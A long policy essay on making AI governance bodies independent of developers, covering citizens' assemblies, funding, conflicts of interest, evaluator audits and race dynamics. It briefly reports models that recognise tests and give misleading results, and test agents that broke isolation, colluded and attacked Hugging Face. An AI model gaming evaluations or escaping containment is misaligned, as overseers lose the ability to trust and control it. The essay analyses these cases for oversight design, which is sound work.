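An AI body could make an assembly's recommendations harder to block by having them take effect by default. Suppose a recommendation supported by 75% of the assembly came into force after 60 days unless 10 of the board's 15 members voted to reject it. Industry's five board members would need five allies to block it, rather than the one they would need if the board had to adopt each recommendation by 10 votes.

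### Experiments run by AI companies

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have members of the public write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also excluded people who had never come across generative AI.

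Participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers were left with 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant suggestions. A computer analysis split participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and they kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, while one with 86% in both would score 0.74 and pass.

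*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the multiplication lets a large dissenting group block a statement that most participants like. But it does not protect a minority too small to form a group. If 5% of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score 0.90.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well in language and mathematics, so public input needn't make a model less capable. The experiment did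 not measure how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

Researchers from Anthropic and the project chose the question, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and decided which suggestions were relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. Removing it was reasonable for a chatbot, but would be a policy decision for a model that can send email. Anthropic was not obliged to use the result. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with comments from the model and a few outside experts.

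In 2023, OpenAI paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public. It chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and said from the start that their experiments would not bind its decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it "never amounted to anything close" to what OpenAI's reach could support.

The company later tested public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. All could read English, and about a third lived in the US. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

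That figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that training on human preferences probably influenced how its model read the document. Internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, which override the others. OpenAI did publish the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

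Landemore also describes larger exercises. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The companies chose the subjects and did not have to act on the answers.

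### Assemblies outside the companies

Public bodies, universities and charities have also begun to hold assemblies on AI, though mostly on how to use it. In Ireland, a patients' organisation convened a jury of 24 people, which called for strong legislation on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals in November 2025. The organisers of both could publish the recommendations but had no power to carry them out.

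Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, was better placed to act on residents' advice because it asked them how its own government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents, drawn by lottery, spent three weekends on the question and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can act on those itself, but it has no say over what frontier developers build.

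National governments have more power, and some politicians want them to try citizens' assemblies. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in June an Irish parliamentary committee had recommended a national assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and made recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue. Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first subject was climate.

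A global assembly might help slow the race between developers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that developers and governments would prefer to slow down together, but keep racing because they don't trust their rivals to do the same. They need independent checks and a witness that every side believes. An evaluator hired by a developer and using that developer's own safety limits can't reassure a rival government. Members of a global assembly would have less reason to favour any one side. But they couldn't inspect a model themselves, so the assembly would be only as trustworthy as the evaluators who gave it evidence.

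Because citizens' assemblies are slow, Landemore proposes starting with a consultation through AI companies' products, some of which have about a billion users. AI models would condense the answers into a draft global constitution within months. Participants would then revise it in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies would follow if there was time. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures.

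A billion answers would remove the effect of chance, but they would still leave out people who don't use AI, much as the unbalanced lottery left out people who distrust consultations. The plan also gives the companies a lot of control over a process meant to restrain them. If a body used this method, the companies should only deliver the invitations. An independent organisation should write the questions, hold the answers and publish an anonymised version so that others could produce competing summaries.

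### Does taking part give the public any power?

Critics suspect that companies and governments hold these exercises to gain legitimacy without sharing power. The company experiments don't rule this out, because the company kept the final decision every time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a similar warning from two contributors who studied online participation in the US and Singapore. They found that people can take part without having real influence unless institutions commit to acting on their input.

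Landemore replies that public views can restrain powerful parties even when no court can enforce them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no legal force of its own, yet campaigners cite it, and ignoring it does some harm to a government's reputation. Landemore concedes that many countries that signed it violate it daily.

Public opinion has so far done little to restrain US AI policy. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause, and argues that a few executives and officials are making the decisions in private. Recommendations from a citizens' assembly are more specific than general opinion, and they should be harder to dismiss because the members have heard opposing arguments. The French government broke many of its promises, but the public could see which ones because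 the assembly's members had published 149 proposals and later reconvened to grade the results.

The reply is partly right, but it works best when the decision-maker has promised something that outsiders can check. Counting accepted recommendations isn't enough. If a developer accepts 16 out of 20 recommendations but had already planned to do 15 of them, the public has changed only one decision, and the developer can still advertise an acceptance rate of 80%. To prevent this, the developer could deposit its existing plans with an independent official before the assembly meets, and the official could publish them alongside the developer's response.

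A developer may refuse to publish the terms of a public consultation in advance, but it needs other people's help to make the consultation credible. Universities, charities and experts invited to run one could decline until the developer publishes who will write the question, when it will respond and which decisions the result can change.

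## Securing money, experts and evidence that do not depend on developers

A university can turn down a developer's invitation more easily if the developer does not fund its laboratory. Similarly, good rules on seats and votes will not help a governance body much if a developer pays its staff, employs its experts and supplies all its test results. Ending one form of dependence can leave the others in place. For example, an evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to test a model before its release.

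### Gifts and trusts

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit organisation in which companies and civil society could agree on good practice. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from it in October 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. An organisation that works by agreement among its members is unlikely to call for such a ban, whoever its funders are, so the companies' money was probably only part of the problem.

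The partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, and Costa Rica's science minister jointly led the work on safe AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the minister argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The partnership's corporate members support it, but that has not stopped Finlay from asking for rules that would cost them money. However, this was an easy time to ask, because several heads of AI companies had called for slower development in the week before the article appeared.

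Meta's Oversight Board, which decides what some Facebook and Instagram users may post, has better protection. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. In 2025 Meta said it would provide at least $35 million a year until 2027. At that rate, $130 million would last less than four years, and as the money ran down the board would have reason to wonder whether Meta would renew its support. A charter could require the trust always to hold five years' spending. If a company stopped paying after a hostile ruling, the board could then keep working for another five years.

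Funding a body through a trust doesn't give it influence over decisions that nobody refers to it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the US and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April its Oversight Board, which is funded through a trust, complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. The trust helped the board to criticise Meta, but it could not make Meta consult the board first.

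An endowment could remove the need for renewals. If a body can safely spend 4% of its investments each year, it needs $875 million to spend $35 million a year indefinitely, or $2.5 billion to spend $100 million. An ordinary stock index fund could easily put 30% of that $2.5 billion in companies that profit from AI. A ruling that knocked 20% off those shares would then cost the endowment $150 million, more than a year's budget. The body should therefore exclude developers and their main suppliers from its portfolio, even if this lowers its returns.

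### Levies and pooled public funds

Companies find it harder to threaten to withdraw funding when it comes from a compulsory levy. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, mostly from a compulsory fee on those companies in proportion to their market value. Companies can still try to persuade politicians to change the arrangement. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the provision did not get through the Senate.

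Compulsory fees that come with conditions can also give the payers influence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, and it negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Faster reviews may well be good for patients, but an AI body should not have to bargain over its working methods with the companies it oversees.

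Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year in revenue and pay 0.1% of it, or $100 million, to a governance body. If the body delayed a model that would have earned $10 billion, it would lose $10 million of its own income. The US accounting board's method avoids this by setting a budget first and then dividing the cost among companies. A delay would then change how much each developer paid but not the total.

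An international body can't collect taxes, so it would need governments either to collect the levy or to contribute public money. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which according to Daily Tribune (2026) aims to raise $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. The fund is meant to spread access to AI, not to oversee developers, but who contributes still matters. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the fund may not end countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure if it relies on money, computing power or experts from the dominant technology companies.

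Pooling contributions stops a donor from reserving its money for a favourite project, but a large donor can still threaten to leave. Capping each contribution limits how much money the body would lose if a donor left. The comparison below assumes a body that spends $100 million a year.

| Source of money | How the body raises $100 million a year | If the largest contributor dislikes a decision |
|---|---|---|
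| Earmarked gifts | Donors pay for particular projects, and one gives 40% of the total | The body could lose $40 million, and the projects it paid for |
| Pooled public fund | Governments contribute up to 10% each | The body could lose $10 million |
| Endowment | It spends 4% of $2.5 billion | It loses nothing, unless the contributor also chooses the trustees |
| Levy | Developers share the cost in proportion to revenue | It loses nothing, unless the contributor persuades legislators to cut the levy |

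A levy with a reserve of several years' spending looks best wherever a legislature will pass one. The endowment is safer from politicians, but it needs $2.5 billion at the start, and the people most able to give that much include AI company founders and investors.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on donations for its funding and partly on technology companies for its experts. It summarises AI research for governments and presents its findings at the UN Global Dialogue. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how the UN chooses the 40 members. The Secretary-General invites applications, using published criteria, and recommends a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two members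 may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 despite US opposition, and their terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The limit on affiliations stops one company from filling the panel, but twenty companies with two employees each could still hold all 40 seats. In practice, most members are academics. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

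Four members can't outvote the other 36, and they may know things about frontier AI that the others don't. But readers of the panel's work need to know what its members stand to gain from it. A June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text requires them to disclose all conflicts when nominated and to keep the information up to date after appointment, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

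Money is similarly hard to trace. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions that would be public. In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, for money and help in kind, but gives no amounts. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes that Spain had helped to lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting. Spain may well want to support a body it helped to create, but outsiders cannot tell whether it covers 5% or 50% of the panel's costs.

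Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise these gaps but say they are "not evidence of capture". They also object that the panel bases its claims about what AI can do largely on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. One of their examples is the report's estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months.

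That example is weaker than it looks, because the best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models and says developers do not pay it for its evaluations. But when a developer measures its own benchmark scores, it can choose which ones to publish. A panel could mark every figure in its reports to show whether a developer produced it, whether an outsider repeated the test, and who paid the outsider.

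Tucker and colleagues recommend five changes:

1. Publish the panel's method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, submissions of evidence and responses to outside experts.
3. Present competing scientific views, and say how certain each finding is.
4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a standing committee that can keep members out of discussions in which they have a conflict.
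5. Pool or ring-fence donations, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat.

The panel could make the first three changes itself. The last two would do most to prevent capture, but they need governments and UN officials to act. Publishing detailed records of discussions may make members speak less freely and could show lobbyists which members to approach. Summaries that gave the arguments without names would avoid most of these problems.

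The panel can answer some of the criticism. It says in its report that it had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. Each member has promised, as a UN expert, not to take instructions from any government or other source. The members had only about three months between their first meeting and publication, and the United Nations (2026) describes the report as preliminary and says a comprehensive one will follow in 2027. According to Mila, the research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, the panel makes no policy recommendations to keep its work from becoming politicised. The UN employees who help with drafting already answer to the panel on substance.

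These protections guard against orders from outside but do less about private interests, because a member who owns a developer's shares doesn't need instructions to know what would raise their price. Oweke also points out that the panel has to write its own rules of procedure, since governments could not agree on detailed ones. It could therefore start publishing its members' interests without another resolution, if the members agreed.

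Readers of the criticism had this kind of disclosure. Dignum states that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article says it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel. Readers can take both facts into account, though neither makes the argument wrong.

### What experts should have to declare

Older scientific bodies differ in how much they publish about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency (2024) publishes the declaration of interests and CV of every expert it uses. Experts advising the World Health Organization declare their interests on confidential forms, but if an expert with a relevant interest stays on, WHO guidelines require staff to disclose that interest to the meeting and in its report. A separate WHO manual is weaker, allowing publications to include such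 interests if the Director-General thinks this is in the organisation's best interests. The IPCC (2024), the UN's climate science panel, also keeps its forms confidential. In exceptional cases, it lets an author with a conflict that can't be resolved continue because nobody else could make the same contribution. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

Suppose an AI body applied each set of rules to an expert who owns $50,000 of a developer's shares, left a job there two years ago and intends to return.

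| | European Medicines Agency | WHO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares | The expert cannot take part while owning them, but faces no restriction after selling | They count as significant because they exceed $5,000, so staff choose between disclosure, partial exclusion and full exclusion | The expert declares them if they are significant and relevant, and can sell them or stay out of some discussions |
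| The old job | It restricts work on matters involving the developer for three years | It counts as current because it falls within four years | It does not count if it can no longer affect the expert's behaviour |
| The plan to return | The expert must report it at once and stop taking part | A possible future interest does not count | It counts once there is an application |
| Who can read the declaration | Anyone | Staff, who disclose relevant interests | Reviewers, unless the panel tolerates an unresolved conflict |

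The European rules are the strictest overall, though an expert could sell shares one day and join a discussion the next. They also cover the promise of a future job, which the other two sets of rules mostly miss. WHO has tightened its rules over time, cutting the threshold for a significant financial interest from $10,000 to $5,000 (WHO, 2014). Before it appoints advisers, it also publishes their names and short biographies at least two weeks ahead of the first meeting and asks the public for information about them. This could work well for AI, where former colleagues may know about a consultancy that an expert forgot to mention.

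The EU went further for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The European Union's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four employees of US technology companies on the UN panel would therefore probably be ineligible for the EU one. The text accompanying the rule says members' declarations should be public.

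The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent so much on universities and think tanks that the European Commission could not "actively manage" the resulting conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, but excluding everyone whose university takes industry money would rule out many of the best researchers. A useful alternative is to restrict their roles, as the European Medicines Agency does. When a company funds an expert's work through a grant to the institution, the expert can usually still be an ordinary member, but can't chair a discussion of that company's drugs or lead the assessment of them.

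Strict conflict-of-interest rules may also leave too few experts. Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports this objection from the European drug companies' federation, which has an interest in weaker rules. The shortage could be worse in AI. If only 1,000 people could judge a frontier developer's safety case, and 800 of them worked for developers or owned shares in them, a 40-member panel would need a fifth of the remaining 200.

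The medicines agency invites some experts with conflicts of interest as witnesses, who give evidence and answer questions but take no part in the deliberations or conclusions. An AI body could do the same with developers' engineers, and keep its seats for people with no current tie to a developer. It would have to pay those members properly, since someone who gives up consultancy fees for three years shouldn't also have to work for nothing. It would also need a rule for former employees who own shares in a private company and cannot easily sell them. They should be witnesses until they have sold, because even if they put the shares in a blind trust, they would still know what was in it.

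The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, which it treats as a strongly held view that the person does not stand to profit from. It manages bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Tucker and colleagues are complaining of bias in this sense when they say that the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members. To answer that complaint, the panel would have to explain how it ranked its subjects, because declarations of shareholdings would not settle it.

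### Factories and their auditors in Gujarat

Even honest experts will reach wrong conclusions from false data. The best evidence on how to get honest data comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factories in the study could choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. Auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, and those who filed false reports could lose their licences. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples. Factories said they paid about $480 on average for an audit, when the samples alone would have cost around $800 at a textile factory.

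Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and chose about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
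- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

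The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges secretly repeated readings at some of these factories too, so the researchers could check auditors' reports under both systems. The evidence was clearest for particulates, a form of air pollution. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

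| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor was assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| When the colleges repeated the tests | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories assigned to them under the new one. The improvement therefore came largely from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

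The factories also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, such penalties had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

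Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. An assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the samples. The new system did not end false reporting or lead more factories to submit audits. In both groups, roughly 30% to 35% of factories submitted none in a typical year.

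### What carries over to AI

Much the same conflict arises when a developer chooses and pays the organisation that tests its model, because the developer may not rehire an evaluator that finds serious problems. A governance body could collect the money through a levy, assign evaluators itself and pay another organisation to repeat some of the tests. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and a thorough evaluation costs $2 million. The 20 evaluations would cost $40 million, and repeating a fifth of them would add $8 million. The total of $48 million is less than half of what the levy described above would raise.

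A designer can also use the researchers' method for spotting false reports. If the limit for dangerous answers is 1% and many developers report results of 0.8% or 0.9%, the body should repeat those tests first. A price well below the cost of the work is another warning sign.

A random check of 20% would work less well for AI, however. In Gujarat false reports were common, so a modest number of checks found many of them. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model and the body repeats 10 chosen at random. If the evaluator falsified 10 results, the body has a 92% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If the evaluator falsified only one, the chance is 20%, and that one might be the test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The body should repeat the most important tests every time and choose at random among the rest.

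AI systems are also harder to measure than factory pollution. The colleges in Gujarat used the same standard methods as the auditors, and chemists agree on what a particulate reading means. Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether an AI system would deceive its overseers, and honestly repeating a bad test would only reproduce the wrong answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that some models can recognise when they are being tested and give misleading results. An unannounced visit will catch a factory manager who runs the filters only for inspections, but an unannounced test won't catch a model that can tell it is a test. Evaluators therefore also need to study how the model behaves in ordinary use and, if they can, what happens inside it.

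Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models for some dangers. Random assignment does little if only one evaluator is qualified, and if there are three, a developer will soon get to know their staff. The pool would need to pay for training new evaluators before it could rely on random assignment. The cut in pollution also depended on a regulator that could turn off a factory's electricity, and better evidence about AI will likewise change less if nobody can act on it.

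### Who pays and admits evaluators in 2026

The UN panel's report describes the institutions needed for independent assessments as embryonic. Existing ones have different sources of funding, but most rely on developers for access.

| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access before release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Voluntary agreements with developers |
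| METR | Donors | Agreements with individual developers |
| Commercial testing firms | Mostly developers, as customers | Contracts with developers |

Public funding makes the government institutes independent of developers' money, but not of their own governments' plans for AI. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that began with £100 million in 2023. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. These decisions do not show that the institute tests Anthropic's models less strictly, but ministers want developers to invest in Britain, so the institute needs the right to publish results without ministers' approval.

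Although METR does not charge developers, it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. Commercial firms are closest to the old system in Gujarat, because the developer selects and pays them. They may still do careful work, since a firm that misses a serious weakness could lose its reputation, and a developer that wants to find flaws before criminals do has a good reason to hire a strict firm. That reason is weaker when a bad result would delay a profitable release.

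Developers also have some control over evaluators they don't pay. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received sensitive information about the model on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. Evaluators that want early access to a developer's next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

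Access granted by a developer can still produce evidence that reflects badly on it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR reported in August that agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that many had joined the attack. But OpenAI already had a public incident to explain when METR came in. A developer has less reason to let investigators examine a problem that nobody outside has noticed.

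A governance body should settle the terms of evaluators' access to models before it needs them. Evaluators need enough time before release, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and records of its reasoning and of earlier incidents. The developer could ask the body to remove details from the published report that would help an attacker, but an independent official should decide, and the body should disclose in the report how much was removed. Developers should not be able to exclude an evaluator because of its last report. If a developer turns away an assigned evaluator, the body should treat the tests as failed until that evaluator gets access.

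## Limiting what profit does to developers' commitments

When a developer gives evaluators three months to test a model, its rivals can use that time to catch up. Rules about who funds a governance body or sits on it don't relieve the resulting pressure to shorten testing.

### Why a developer that slows down alone loses

Suppose two developers compete for $40 billion a year in profit, and each can either slow down for safety testing or race. If both make the same choice, each earns $20 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $35 billion.

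A disaster involving either company's AI would cost each company $100 billion. The yearly chance of a disaster is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race, so the expected cost to each company is $2 billion, $6 billion or $10 billion a year. The table shows each company's earnings after subtracting that cost.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A earns $18 billion; B earns $18 billion | A loses $1 billion; B earns $29 billion |
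| A races | A earns $29 billion; B loses $1 billion | A earns $10 billion; B earns $10 billion |

A and B are each $11 billion better off racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn $10 billion each, although they would each earn $18 billion if both slowed down. A chief executive who believed every figure in the table would still hurt the company by slowing down alone, and would only cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 6%.

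A rule that binds both companies can change this. A fine of more than $11 billion a year for racing would make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that raced, the fine would have to exceed $22 billion, so better inspection allows a smaller fine.

As in the earlier pollution game, companies might also keep a truce without a rule if each threatened to race as soon as the other did. But the threat works only if a company that falls behind can catch up. If a lead of a few months let one developer use AI to speed up its research, its rival might never get the chance to retaliate. A third developer that stayed out of the truce could also take the customers the other two gave up.

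### The calls to slow down in September 2026

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, or "pacing the frontier", in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies backed the idea. On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei asked governments to agree on common testing standards and on ways to verify what models can do.

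Britain's foreign secretary promised to seek a single set of global standards when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure", and China's ambassador promoted open-source models. Six days later, Amodei was at the White House when the administration announced its accord with AI companies.

The payoff table supports reading these calls as sincere, because a company that feared both a disaster and its competitors would ask for a rule that bound everyone. Anthropic's position fits this reading. After going through the company's share prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

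A company with no interest in safety might ask for the same rule. Suppose the leading developer expects its rival to catch up if both race, leaving each with $20 billion, while a slowdown would leave the leader with $30 billion and the rival with $10 billion. The leader gains $10 billion from the rule even if it thinks the risk of disaster is zero. A company also risks little by asking when the US government has already refused. Amodei spoke about a month before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility may have been especially valuable.

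A prospectus is better evidence than a speech, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. A governance body can therefore infer very little from the call to slow down about what Anthropic will do without a rule. Amodei may still have been sincere, since the payoff table predicts that even a worried company will race until there is a rule. A more convincing sign would be support for a rule that burdened the leader most, such as longer testing for whichever model was the most capable.

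### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors owed their legal duties to its charitable purpose. In 2019, it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

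On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff.

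OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

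The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
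- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

The last condition was necessary because, at first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation's shares in OpenAI also give its directors a reason not to stop a release. If stopping one cut the value of those shares by 10%, the foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have given away, and its directors could honestly believe that releasing the model would do more good.

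### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would take the last two seriously.

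The trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to elect the other three. Lichtenberg (*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

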